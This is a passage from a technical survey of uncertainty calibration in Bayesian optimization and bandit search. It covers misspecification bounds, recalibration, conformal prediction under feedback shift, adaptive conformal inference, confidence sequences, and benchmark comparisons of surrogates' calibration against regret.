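Exact calculations can also fail if the program's assumptions about noise are wrong. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (2021) examines algorithms tuned to have the lowest possible average regret for normal rewards with a stated variance. If the true variance is larger, the intervals are too narrow, and the probability of a regret above $x$ falls more slowly than $1/x$, up to a limit set by the number of rounds, $T$. If the probability fell exactly as $1/x$, average regret would grow like $\log T$, so with the slower fall it grows faster than $\log T$. Any excess variance, however small, has this effect in the long run, and correlation between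 successive rewards can too. Most runs may still go well, with a few very bad ones dominating the average.

### Bounds for models that are slightly wrong

Another line of work accepts that the model is wrong and asks how much a search can lose. Let $\varepsilon$ now be the largest distance, over all inputs, between the true function and the closest function that the model allows. *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2021) analyzes a confidence-bound rule that knows $\varepsilon$ and widens its intervals to allow for it. Where the ordinary rule adds $\beta_t$ standard deviations to the predicted mean, this one adds

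$$\beta_t+\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt t}{\sqrt\lambda}$$

of them, where $\lambda$ is a constant that represents noise. With $\lambda=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the extra term is 0.5 after 100 rounds and 5 after 10,000. Noise averages out as data accumulate, but the model's error does not, so the multiplier has to grow while the standard deviations shrink.

The misspecification adds a term of order $\varepsilon T\sqrt{\gamma_T}$ to the bound on cumulative regret, where $\gamma_T$ is the maximum information gain, the most that $T$ evaluations could reveal about the function under the model. This term grows at least linearly with $T$, so the bound does not guarantee that the average regret per round falls to zero. A separate regret bound for Li and Luo's tempered search, which assumes extra noise instead, appeared in 2026.

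Part of the loss arises because a model's error can grow in its predictions. Maran and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*, point out that when the program chooses its own data, an error of $\varepsilon$ in even a linear model with $d$ coefficients can grow to about $\sqrt d\,\varepsilon$ in its prediction at a particular input. With 100 coefficients, the error can grow about tenfold. A richer model can therefore do worse than a simpler one, even with unlimited data.

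Maran and Szepesvári reduced the damage by splitting the search region into parts and fitting a separate model to each, so that an error in one part does not distort predictions in another. Under assumptions about how quickly the kernel's complexity falls within small parts, they obtained a regret bound of order

$$\sqrt{\gamma_T T}+\varepsilon T,$$

apart from logarithmic factors. If $\gamma_T$ is 20 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the misspecification term falls from about 0.045 per round to 0.01, ignoring constants. The remaining term is still proportional to $T$, but it now allows a loss per round no larger than the order of the model's own error.

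A small error matters more when the options are close. An error of 0.02 does little harm when the best option leads by 0.5, but it can reverse the order of options that differ by 0.01. *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (2025) notes that standard linear algorithms have regret proportional to $T$ when the errors are unrestricted. Suitable optimistic algorithms still achieve logarithmic regret if each option's error is small in proportion to its gap from the best option.

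### How often failure happens

These proofs do not show how often real searches fail. Bull and Yarotsky chose their functions after fixing the search method, and put the pit where the method would not look. The same approach can make any method fail, calibrated or not, if it has forty evaluations and the pit can be as narrow as needed. They also proved that for some methods, more evaluations do not fix the problem.

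Failure probabilities are hard to estimate even where a theorem gives a lower limit. Slivkins and colleagues prove that a greedy program facing a decoy gets stuck with positive probability, but their general lower limit shrinks exponentially with the ratio of the number of options to the square of a gap between reward functions. They say that the actual probability may be quite low. They also cite large experiments in which a greedy program did well on some tasks while others required exploration.

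Worst-case guarantees are also a poor guide to performance within a budget. Bull proves that spreading all the evaluations evenly in advance, and ignoring the results until the end, achieves the best possible worst-case rate of convergence. Yet he expects any good adaptive search to beat this method in practice. He suggests that the time a search takes to find the region around the minimum may matter more than its rate of convergence. That time depends on the functions people actually optimize and on how accurate the model is about values below the best result so far.

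## Methods of correcting intervals and what their guarantees assume

Engineers correct a model's intervals by comparing its past predictions with the outcomes and adjusting later intervals accordingly. This works if later cases resemble earlier ones, but a decision loop selects its own cases, which tends to make them different. Some methods account for this selection. Others assume nothing about the data but guarantee coverage only on average over many rounds.

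### Rescaling the standard deviation

The simplest correction multiplies every standard deviation by the same factor. The engineer holds out $N$ results, fits the surrogate to the rest and divides each held-out error by the standard deviation that the model reported for it. If the errors are normal, the factor that makes the held-out results most probable is

$$c=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{y_i-m_i}{s_i}\right)^2}.$$

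If a model reports a standard deviation of 0.20 but its errors have a standard deviation of 0.50, the correction multiplies the reported value by about 2.5. In the earlier choice between two designs, this would undo the narrowing, and the loop would try the unfamiliar design B again.

With enough held-out results from the same source as the later cases, the scaling factor makes predicted variances match squared errors on average. The intervals then have correct coverage if the standardized errors are normal and have the same spread across all cases. The factor is unreliable when estimated from a small sample. With twenty independent errors, it has a 95% chance of falling between 0.69 and 1.31 times the right value.

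A single factor also cannot correct intervals that are too wide in some places and too narrow in others. For the model whose 90% intervals cover 97% of outcomes near familiar settings and 55% elsewhere, five in six held-out cases are near familiar settings. If its errors are normal, the factor is 1.13, which raises coverage to 98.6% and 61%. In a search that minimizes $m-\beta s$, multiplying every $s$ by $c$ has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by $c$, so rescaling is just another way to tune $\beta$.

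### Recalibration with a monotone curve

Rescaling leaves the predictive distribution normal. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) proposed a more flexible correction that replaces stated probabilities with observed ones. For each case in a separate calibration set, the program computes the PIT value $F_i(y_i)$, the outcome's position in its predictive distribution. It then calculates the share of these values at or below each level $p$ and fits a nondecreasing curve $R$ to the shares. The corrected probability that an outcome is at most $y$ is $R(F(y))$. For example, if only 80 of 100 outcomes fell below the model's 95% quantiles, the program relabels the 95% quantile as the 80% quantile.

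If the estimated curve $R$ were the true curve, the corrected forecasts would be exactly calibrated on average, even if the original model were poor. The estimated curve approaches the true one as the calibration set grows, if the cases are independent draws from one source. Kuleshov and colleagues tested the method on eight data sets with 194 to 8,192 cases each. It lowered a Bayesian neural network's calibration error on all eight data sets, including one where the error fell from 0.205 to 0.017. For a Bayesian linear model, which was often better calibrated before correction, it lowered the error on six data sets and raised it slightly on two.

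A small calibration set can cause a search to wrongly rule out a design. Suppose the model is already calibrated and gives design B a 21% chance of beating the best score so far. With eight calibration cases, there is a 15% chance that no PIT value falls below 0.21. The observed cumulative curve of PIT values is then zero up to that level, and a program that uses the curve directly assigns B a zero chance of beating the best score.

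Another limit, which more data cannot remove, is that the same curve applies to every input. In the example with coverage of 97% and 55%, the 90% intervals already cover 90% of outcomes overall, so the curve leaves them unchanged. Kuleshov and Deshpande (2021), in *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation*, aimed for distribution calibration, the stronger property under which the best way to use a forecast is to act as if it were correct. Their procedure estimates how outcomes are distributed given a few numbers that summarize the forecast, and its guarantee assumes enough data to estimate those distributions well.

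A related method corrects predicted averages with a monotone curve. The corrected predictions are calibrated on the cases used to fit the curve, but not necessarily on new ones. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel therefore construct intervals that contain a calibrated prediction with a stated probability at any sample size, if the data are exchangeable.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also works at any sample size, and it requires nothing of the model. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, begin with the simplest version, split conformal prediction. For a miss rate of $\alpha$, the program

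1. fits the model to part of the data,
2. computes the absolute prediction errors on the $n$ results it held out,
3. sorts these errors and takes the $k$-th smallest, where $k$ is $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ rounded up,
4. reports the model's prediction for the new case, plus or minus that error.

With 19 held-out errors and a nominal level of 90%, $k$ is $0.9\times20=18$. If the 18th smallest error is 0.7, the interval extends 0.7 on either side of the prediction.

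The proof ranks the new case's unknown error among the 19 others, from smallest to largest. If the 20 cases are exchangeable and no two errors are equal, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. The interval misses only when the new error ranks 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 2/20, so coverage is exactly 90%. This holds however inaccurate the model is, but an inaccurate model has large errors and so gets wide intervals.

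The formula uses $n+1$ to include the new case. With 20 held-out errors, intervals based on the 18th smallest would cover only 18/21 of new outcomes, or 85.7%, so the method uses the 19th. Rounding up makes the intervals slightly wider than necessary, but if there are no ties, coverage exceeds the nominal level by at most $1/(n+1)$, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) shows.

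With nine held-out errors, a 90% conformal prediction interval uses the largest. With eight, the formula requires the ninth smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the only interval that carries the guarantee is infinitely wide. A 95% interval needs at least 19 errors and a 99% interval at least 99. The engineer who crashed five cars of one design could still compute a finite interval from the t distribution because she assumed that the results were normal. Conformal prediction doesn't need that assumption, but it needs more data. Nine held-out runs of her slow simulation would take seven and a half days if it ran without stopping, or a week and a half if she could run it only on some days, and she could have spent that time searching.

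The split conformal guarantee is for coverage of the next case, averaged over possible calibration sets. The intervals from any one set may have higher or lower coverage than that average. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) derives the distribution of coverage given the calibration set. If no errors are tied, it is a beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$, where $n$ is the number of calibration errors and the $k$-th smallest sets the interval width. For nominal 90% intervals, its standard deviation is 6.5 percentage points with 19 errors and just under one point with 999. With 19 errors, 8% of calibration sets give intervals that cover less than 80% of new outcomes.

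### Intervals that vary with the input

The basic version gives every input an interval of the same width. To vary the width, the program can divide each error by the model's standard deviation $s$ before sorting. The interval is then $m\pm qs$, where $q$ is the $k$-th smallest standardized error. This also rescales the standard deviations by one factor, but it chooses the factor by rank, so it doesn't need normal errors.

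Conformalized quantile regression instead starts with a model trained to predict two quantiles, such as the 5% and 95% quantiles, for each input. The score of a held-out outcome is

$$\max\{\hat q_{5\%}(x)-y,\; y-\hat q_{95\%}(x)\}.$$

An outcome 0.3 units above the upper quantile scores 0.3, and one inside the interval scores minus its distance from the nearer end. The program takes the $k$-th smallest score and moves both ends outward by that amount. If the original intervals were too wide, the amount can be negative, which moves the ends inward, as *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes* (2022) points out. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019) proves the usual coverage guarantee for exchangeable data, and its interval widths vary with the noise at each input.

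Coverage is still an average over inputs. The ranking argument relies on the new case being a random member of the whole group, and it doesn't identify which members have the large errors. The intervals could still cover 97% of outcomes in familiar settings and 55% elsewhere. An engineer could calibrate steel and aluminum designs separately to get 90% coverage for each, but she would need at least nine errors from each group to get finite intervals.

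### Why a loop breaks exchangeability

In a decision loop, the model's predictions determine which case comes next. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calls this feedback covariate shift. The relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same, but the distribution of the next input depends on the data collected so far. The next case is therefore not independent of the earlier ones or drawn from the same distribution.

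In the earlier example of ten equally good designs, 90% intervals covered the true score of the design with the lowest estimate only 60% of the time. Split conformal prediction would not reveal this undercoverage even with unlimited held-out data, because the held-out cases were not chosen for their low estimates.

### Weighting errors by the probability of selection

If the program knows how its choices differ from the earlier sample, it can correct for the difference. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) gives each held-out error the weight

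$$w(x)=\frac{\text{probability density of choosing } x \text{ now}}{\text{probability density of } x \text{ in the earlier sample}}$$

and replaces the $k$-th smallest error with a weighted quantile. The new case has a weight too. Since its error is still unknown, the method treats it as infinite.

Suppose 10% of the engineer's original designs had thick panels, and the program now chooses a thick-panel design half the time, at random within each type. Errors on thick-panel designs get a weight of 5, and the others get 0.56. If the new design has thick panels, a 90% interval is finite only when the weights of the held-out errors add up to at least 45, which is nine times 5. Their average weight is about 1, so this takes about 45 held-out errors instead of nine. More data is needed as the program's choices move further from the original sample.

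This version assumes that the selection probabilities do not depend on the held-out data. Fannjiang and colleagues extended it to a model that chooses the next input after training on all the data. For each possible outcome $y$, their method adds the new input with that outcome to the data, then leaves out each case in turn, refits the model to the others and predicts the case left out. It weights each case's error using the probability that the refitted model would have selected that case. The interval contains every $y$ for which the error on the new input is no larger than the weighted 90% quantile of the errors.

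The theorem guarantees at least the nominal coverage at the next point, for any model and sample size. It requires that the program's selection probabilities be known and that the program select only inputs that could have appeared in the original sample. These conditions rule out the usual search over continuous settings, which always tests the point with the best score. The search would have to choose points at random instead, giving better-scoring points a higher probability.

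Fannjiang and colleagues selected proteins from a library of 8,192 variants whose brightness was already known. The probability of selecting a variant was proportional to $e^{\lambda m}$, where $m$ was its predicted brightness. With $\lambda=6$, a variant was 20 times as likely to be selected as one with a predicted brightness 0.5 lower. With 96 training cases and 111 candidate outcomes, a direct calculation would take over 10,000 model fits. A shortcut for ridge regression, a kind of linear model, reduces this to 97, and there is also a shortcut for Gaussian processes.

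### Several steps of feedback

Each choice in a search also depends on all the previous ones. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, proved that weighted conformal prediction can in principle handle any joint distribution that has a density. Computing the weights generally requires knowing that density and evaluating it for every possible order of the data, so the number of calculations grows like $(n+1)!$. If the loop's selection rules are known, the unknown relationship between inputs and outcomes cancels out of the weights. But five steps after an initial sample of 32, the exact formula still has about 52 million terms ($33\times34\times35\times36\times37$).

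Prinster and colleagues therefore kept only the terms for the most recent steps, which made the guarantee approximate. With two steps, the number falls to about 1,300. In 1,000 simulated protein searches of five steps each, this version stayed at or above the target coverage throughout, while ordinary conformal prediction and the one-step method fell below it at some steps. With a neural network as the model, versions using three or four steps maintained coverage for ten steps, but some of their intervals were infinitely wide. Limiting how strongly the program favored its preferred candidates kept the intervals finite while maintaining coverage.

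A search that uses the intervals to choose its next action creates a further dependence. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that the earlier guarantees cover only a selection rule fixed in advance, not one that the program selects because its intervals look good.

One method starts with a rule known to be safe and limits how much more likely a new rule can make any action. If the safe rule proposes an infeasible design 2% of the time, and the new rule makes no design more than five times as likely, the new rule proposes infeasible designs at most 10% of the time. The method uses data from the safe rule to find a less cautious limit. It starts close to the safe rule and loosens the limit while the estimated risk, plus a margin for error, stays within the user's tolerance. The guarantee holds for the next action under conditions on the procedure's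 stability, but it applies to average loss rather than interval coverage.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies a similar approach to controllers that keep machines safe and stable. An error threshold calibrated under one control policy is valid only for that policy. When the policy changes, the method adds an offset for the largest change in error the new policy could cause. The engineer has to supply a bound on that change.

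### Adaptive conformal inference

When nobody knows how the next case will differ from earlier ones, a program can widen its intervals after a miss and narrow them after a hit. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, did this by adjusting the miss rate for which the program builds each interval. If $\alpha$ is the target and $\alpha_t$ the rate used in round $t$, the update is

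$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and $\gamma$ is the step size. The table shows five rounds with $\alpha=0.1$, $\gamma=0.05$ and a normal predictive distribution.

| Round | Miss rate used, $\alpha_t$ | Standard deviations on each side | Outcome | Next miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 1.64 | hit | 0.105 |
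| 2 | 0.105 | 1.62 | miss | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 1.88 | miss | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 2.43 | hit | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 2.33 | hit | 0.025 |

One miss offsets nine hits, so the rate settles only if the program misses one time in ten. If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the program issues an infinite interval, which cannot miss. If it rises above 1, the program issues an empty interval, which cannot hit. The rate therefore always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up the updates then gives

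$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

The bound on the gap between the miss rate and its target holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an adversary chooses. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 in their experiments. With that step size and a starting value of $\alpha_1=0.1$, the bound is 181 divided by the number of rounds. After 10,000 rounds, the miss rate is within 1.8 percentage points of the target, but the bound gives no information about the first 200 rounds. A step size of 0.05 lowers the bound to 19 divided by the number of rounds, which is still 48 percentage points after a search of forty evaluations.

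Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of daily stock volatility. Intervals with a fixed nominal level failed to cover the volatility of Fannie Mae shares during the 2008 financial crisis, whereas the adaptive intervals kept their coverage over two-year windows close to 90%. The forecasts in that test did not affect which outcomes the researchers saw. The method has had mixed results in loops where predictions determine which data are collected. In simulated searches by Prinster and colleagues that always favored the most uncertain inputs, its coverage fell below the target during the 70 steps.

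*Coverage You Can Steer* (2026) applied adaptive conformal inference to an automated search for neural network designs, where the intervals of a Gaussian process covered about 99% of outcomes whatever nominal level the researchers requested. Updating on hits and misses would narrow such intervals, but it can also narrow intervals that are already too narrow. In the earlier loop that made nineteen of its twenty evaluations near familiar settings, overall coverage was 95%, so the method would shrink all the intervals until overall coverage fell to 90%. If the loop's choices didn't change, coverage in unfamiliar settings would fall from 55% to about 46%.

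### The cost of a long-run guarantee

A guarantee of average coverage over time does not guarantee coverage in any single round. A program that issues infinite intervals in nine of every ten rounds and an empty interval in the tenth has long-run coverage of exactly 90%. If the data can be arbitrary, no useful guarantee for the next round is possible, because an adversary who knows the interval can choose an outcome outside it. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) therefore aims for both correct average coverage and short intervals.

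*Online selective conformal inference* (2025) notes that the chance of a miss in a given round of adaptive conformal inference may be far from the target even if the cases are independent draws from one source, because the update reacts to every hit and miss, including those due to chance. A smaller update step reduces this fluctuation but slows the response to real change. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a method that adapts to the size of the changes, and gives bounds for short periods under assumptions about how smoothly the errors are distributed.

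Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, worked out how much of this cost is unavoidable. They considered programs whose long-run coverage must stay within about $T^{-\beta}$ of the target on every possible sequence, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1 and $T$ is the number of rounds. They then measured how far such a program's coverage is from the target in each round when the data are in fact independent draws from one source. Summed over all rounds, the smallest achievable deviation is of order

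$$T^{\max\{1/2,\,\beta\}}.$$

Split conformal prediction has a sum of order $\sqrt T$ on such data. A long-run guarantee therefore increases the sum by at most a constant factor if $\beta$ is at most 1/2, but makes individual rounds worse if $\beta$ is larger. For 10,000 rounds, the sum is of order 100 for $\beta=0.5$, about 1,600 for $\beta=0.8$ and 10,000 for $\beta=1$.

The threshold comes from chance variation in the number of misses. Over 10,000 independent rounds, perfect 90% intervals miss 1,000 times on average, with a standard deviation of 30. A program that must keep its count much closer to 1,000 has to widen good intervals when chance produces too many misses and narrow them when it produces too few. Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step satisfies the strictest condition, $\beta=1$, so its coverage keeps fluctuating.

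Shrinking the steps over time reduces the sum, but not to the lowest achievable order. Under further assumptions, Gui and colleagues found that steps proportional to $t^{-(1-\beta)}$ give a sum of order $T^{(1+\beta)/2}$. With $\beta=0.5$ and 10,000 rounds, that is on the order of 1,000, compared with 100 for their own method, which uses ordinary split conformal intervals and overrides them only when the long-run condition would otherwise fail.

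All these methods need to observe outcomes. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) addresses arbitrary data when the program learns the outcome only if its prediction set contained it. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) considers a program that never sees the outcome of a prediction it uses. In each round, the program can observe the outcome instead of making a prediction. Over $T$ rounds, it does this in a fraction $T^{-1/3}$ of them on average, or about 100 out of 1,000, and its expected coverage falls short of the target by at most an amount of order $T^{-1/3}$.

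### Confidence sequences

A decision loop may stop testing an option when the results look good enough. Ordinary confidence intervals for an average are not valid under such a rule, because each look at the data is another chance for the interval to miss the true mean. If an engineer computes a 95% interval from all the results so far after each of ten equal batches, the probability that at least one of the ten intervals misses the true mean is about 19%.

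A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain the true value:

$$P\big(\theta\in[L_t,U_t]\text{ for every }t\ge1\big)\ge1-\alpha.$$

*Confidence Horizons* (2026) stresses that the intervals in a confidence sequence contain the quantity being estimated at every $t$ simultaneously with probability at least $1-\alpha$, whereas ordinary intervals guarantee that probability separately at each $t$. In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) prove that this definition is equivalent to coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ at every possible stopping time, including those that depend on the data.

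They also give explicit formulas. For independent results with mean $\mu$ and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, one such sequence is

$$\bar y_t\pm1.7\sqrt{\frac{\log\log(2t)+0.72\log(10.4/\alpha)}{t}}.$$

After 100 results, the 95% interval extends 0.40 on either side of the sample mean, compared with 0.20 for an ordinary interval. A more complex calculation by Howard and colleagues keeps the interval less than twice as wide as the ordinary one across a 100,000-fold range of sample sizes.

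Confidence sequences can prevent the permanent mistakes described earlier. Suppose a program tests two options, computes a 97.5% confidence sequence for each one's average cost, and always chooses the option with the lower limit $L_t$ that is smallest. With probability at least 95%, both sequences are correct at every step. The better option's lower limit then never exceeds its true cost, while the worse option's limit rises toward a higher cost as the program keeps trying it, so the program eventually returns to the better option. In the remaining cases, which have a probability of up to 5%, the loss could still grow with the number of rounds. To keep the expected loss from these cases small over $T$ rounds, the program can set $\alpha$ near $1/T$, which adds a $\log T$ term under the square root. Banihashem and colleagues likewise found that intervals must widen as the planned number of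 rounds grows.

The guarantee covers the mean, not the next result. After 100 results with a standard deviation of 1, an interval for the mean extends 0.40 on either side, but a 95% interval for the next result must extend about 1.97. The formula also requires a known limit on the noise. It uses only results from the option in question, so drawing conclusions about untested designs still requires a surrogate, whose kernel may be wrong.

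### Calibration against arbitrary data

Theorists have also asked how well calibrated any forecaster can be when an adversary chooses the outcomes. The standard problem has $T$ rounds, each with a yes-or-no outcome. For each probability the forecaster uses, the calibration error is the difference between the predicted and actual number of "yes" outcomes. The total error is the sum of the absolute values of these differences.

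A deterministic forecaster cannot keep its calibration error small against an adversary who can predict its forecasts, because the adversary can answer "no" whenever the forecast is at least 50% and "yes" otherwise. A forecaster that chooses partly at random can do much better, and the classical methods have a total error of order $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds. They restrict forecasts to a grid of $m$ values, which adds error of order $\sqrt{mT}$ from learning and $T/m$ from rounding. For a million rounds and $m=100$, each term is 10,000, or 0.01 per round.

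In 2025, Dagan and colleagues proved that forecasters can slightly beat the $T^{2/3}$ rate, and that none can guarantee an error below the order of $T^{0.543}$. They did not give a practical way to compute forecasts that beat the $T^{2/3}$ rate. Zhang (2026) supplied an algorithm in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*. Its running time is polynomial, which counts as efficient in theory, but it grows roughly as $T^{3.5}$, so ten times as many rounds take over 3,000 times as long.

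The standard measure of calibration error treats forecasts of 50% and 50.001% as unrelated. Smooth calibration error groups nearby forecasts, and a forecaster can keep it to order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, proved that no forecaster can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The best previous lower bound was of order $T^{1/3}$. Their adversary tracks the running total of outcomes minus forecasts. If this total reaches $\sqrt T/3$ in either direction, the adversary repeats the same outcome until the end, so the forecaster can never bring the total back. To prevent this, the forecaster must adjust its forecasts to cancel earlier errors. But the adversary also shifts the probability of "yes" as the total grows, so these adjustments produce a calibration error of order $\sqrt T$.

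*Calibrated Regression Against an Adversary Without Regret* (Deshpande, Marx and Kuleshov, 2023) uses forecasters of this kind to recalibrate whole predictive distributions, and tests the method in Bayesian optimization. The method divides the probabilities from 0 to 1 into short intervals and runs a separate yes-or-no forecaster for each. When the model outputs a probability, the forecaster for that interval replaces it with a corrected one. All the forecasters update after each outcome. For bounded outcomes, the corrected forecasts become calibrated to within a chosen tolerance, and their average CRPS ends up at most slightly worse than the original model's.

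These results hold for any data, including data from a decision loop, but only on average over the rounds and only for outcomes that the program observes. If the loop never tries design B, its forecasts for B can stay wrong without adding to the calibration error.

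## Benchmark experiments on calibration and search

Benchmark experiments show how searches behave on problems that were not designed to make them fail. Researchers run many complete searches on functions whose best value they know or can estimate, so they can compute regret, which an engineer cannot see during a real search. Several groups have used such experiments to test whether better-calibrated surrogates lead to better settings, and their results differ.

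### Calibration error and regret

Foldager and colleagues compared five surrogates: a Gaussian process, a random forest (the average of many decision trees), an ensemble of ten neural networks, and a small and a larger Bayesian neural network, which approximate a distribution over the network's weights. Each search began with ten random evaluations, followed by 90 selected using expected improvement, a confidence-bound rule or Thompson sampling. The researchers ran searches on 128 standard test functions of one to ten variables, with a little added noise and 20 random starts per function, and on six practical tuning problems, such as choosing the training settings of an image classifier, with 100 starts each.

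They measured each surrogate's mean squared calibration error on 5,000 random test cases, far more than would be practical in a real search. They mainly measured success by total regret, defined here as the gap between the best result so far and the best possible result, summed over all steps. The table shows averages over the three acquisition rules.

| Surrogate | Calibration error, test functions | Total regret, test functions | Calibration error, tuning | Total regret, tuning |
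|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.015 | 18.3 | 0.014 | 1.60 |
| Ensemble of networks | 0.028 | 21.7 | 0.037 | 0.95 |
| Random forest | 0.021 | 38.6 | 0.014 | 1.17 |
| Small Bayesian network | 0.100 | 77.3 | 0.103 | 3.49 |
| Larger Bayesian network | 0.108 | 80.9 | 0.109 | 2.98 |

Choosing every point at random gave a total regret of 67 to 68 on the test functions and 2.6 to 2.8 on the tuning problems, so both Bayesian networks did worse than random search.

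Across all searches, calibration error and total regret had a correlation of 0.28 on the test functions and 0.42 on the tuning problems. Much of this reflects differences between types of surrogate, since the Bayesian networks had both the worst calibration and the highest regret. When Foldager and colleagues controlled for the type of surrogate, the correlation fell to −0.06 on the test functions, which is indistinguishable from zero, and to −0.24 on the tuning problems, where worse calibration within a type went with slightly lower regret. A regression on the tuning problems that also controlled for the problem found only weak and mostly insignificant links.

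An earlier version of the study had the same pattern. Foldager and colleagues ran 1,000 searches per surrogate, all with expected improvement, and measured the regret at the end of each search. The correlation between this final regret and calibration error was 0.16 for the models that the searches produced, and 0.28 for models trained on 100 random points instead. For the Gaussian process, the ensemble and the forest taken separately, every correlation was between −0.04 and 0.07.

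If a model predicts the right means and its errors are normal, a calibration error of 0.015 corresponds to standard deviations about half as large as they should be, and 0.037 to standard deviations about a quarter as large. By this measure, the ensemble was much more overconfident than the Gaussian process on the tuning problems, yet it had the lowest regret. Its predicted means may have suited those problems better.

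Searching also affects calibration. The next table shows the Gaussian process on the test functions.

| Rule for choosing points | Calibration error | Total regret |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.005 | 67.1 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.010 | 28.7 |
| Expected improvement | 0.016 | 13.2 |
| Confidence bound | 0.017 | 12.8 |

The ranking by search performance is the exact reverse of the ranking by calibration. A successful search concentrates on good settings, so the model gets little data from the rest of the space, where most of the random test cases lie. This effect could hide a benefit of calibration within each type of surrogate, so the correlations do not show whether better intervals would help.

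### Narrower and wider intervals

Foldager and colleagues tested the effect of calibration more directly by multiplying every predicted standard deviation by a constant $c$ between 0.0001 and 100. They ran searches with expected improvement on the six tuning problems, with 40 starts each. Calibration was best with $c$ above 1 for every surrogate, so all of them were somewhat overconfident before scaling. But the value of $c$ that gave the best calibration did not give the lowest regret. Widening the intervals quickly increased regret for every surrogate except the larger Bayesian network, although the Gaussian process improved slightly at first. Narrowing them did much less harm and seemed to help the random forest.

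The formula for expected improvement explains part of this. As $c$ grows, the score becomes nearly proportional to the standard deviation, so the program tests settings where the model's predictions are least certain, even if the predicted mean is poor. Reducing $c$ keeps the program close to settings with good predicted means, which was evidently a reasonable strategy on tuning problems with ten random starting points. Very small values of $c$ made the searches behave more like random ones, possibly because expected improvement then rounds to zero almost everywhere and the program can't rank most settings.

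Measuring success by total regret also favors narrow intervals. A search that stays 0.05 above the optimum for all 90 steps has a total regret of 4.5. One that stays 0.20 above it for 40 steps and then finds the optimum has a total regret of 8, although its final result is better. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Foldager and colleagues used final regret in the earlier version and still found that overconfident models generally did better than underconfident ones.

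In that version, regret changed little until calibration error passed about 0.08, then rose quickly. This is a very high threshold. If a model's means are right and its errors are normal, its calibration error cannot exceed 1/12, or about 0.083, however wrong its standard deviations are, and it reaches 0.08 only when they are about 65 times too large or too small. Real surrogates also have wrong means, which add to the error, so calibration error in the experiment may have reached 0.08 with less extreme standard deviations. Even so, a calibration error below 0.08 is no evidence that a model's intervals have roughly the right width.

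### Recalibration during the search

A program can estimate the correction to its standard deviations from its own results, which is less crude than multiplying them by a constant. *Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation Improves Bayesian Optimization* (Deshpande and Kuleshov, 2023) does this by leaving out one result at a time, so no results have to be reserved for calibration. The program refits the surrogate to the other results, records where the omitted one falls in the surrogate's predictive distribution, and uses all these positions to adjust the standard deviations. This requires no extra evaluations of the expensive function.

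Foldager and colleagues tested a version of this procedure that fits a monotone curve to the recorded positions. The table gives their results on the tuning problems.

| Surrogate | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | Total regret before | Total regret after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.0142 | 0.0149 | 1.60 | 1.84 |
| Ensemble of networks | 0.0365 | 0.0418 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
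| Random forest | 0.0135 | 0.0112 | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| Small Bayesian network | 0.1030 | 0.0937 | 3.49 | 4.95 |
| Larger Bayesian network | 0.1087 | 0.1071 | 2.98 | 3.02 |

Recalibration worsened the calibration of the Gaussian process and the ensemble on independent test cases. Total regret rose for every surrogate, although the increase was within the margin of error for the forest and the larger Bayesian network. The forest's final regret fell from 0.0034 to 0.0029.

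In the earlier version, by contrast, recalibration improved calibration on the test functions for every surrogate, and it cut the Gaussian process's calibration error from 0.017 to 0.012. Average total regret still rose from 6.8 to 8.9 for the Gaussian process, and it also rose for the ensemble and the forest.

Deshpande, Marx and Kuleshov (2024), in *Online Calibrated and Conformal Prediction Improves Bayesian Optimization*, came to the opposite conclusion with a related method. For each probability level $p$, the program maintains a corrected level $q$ and uses the model's $q$-quantile where it would have used the $p$-quantile. After each outcome, it updates

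$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\eta\,(p-o_t),$$

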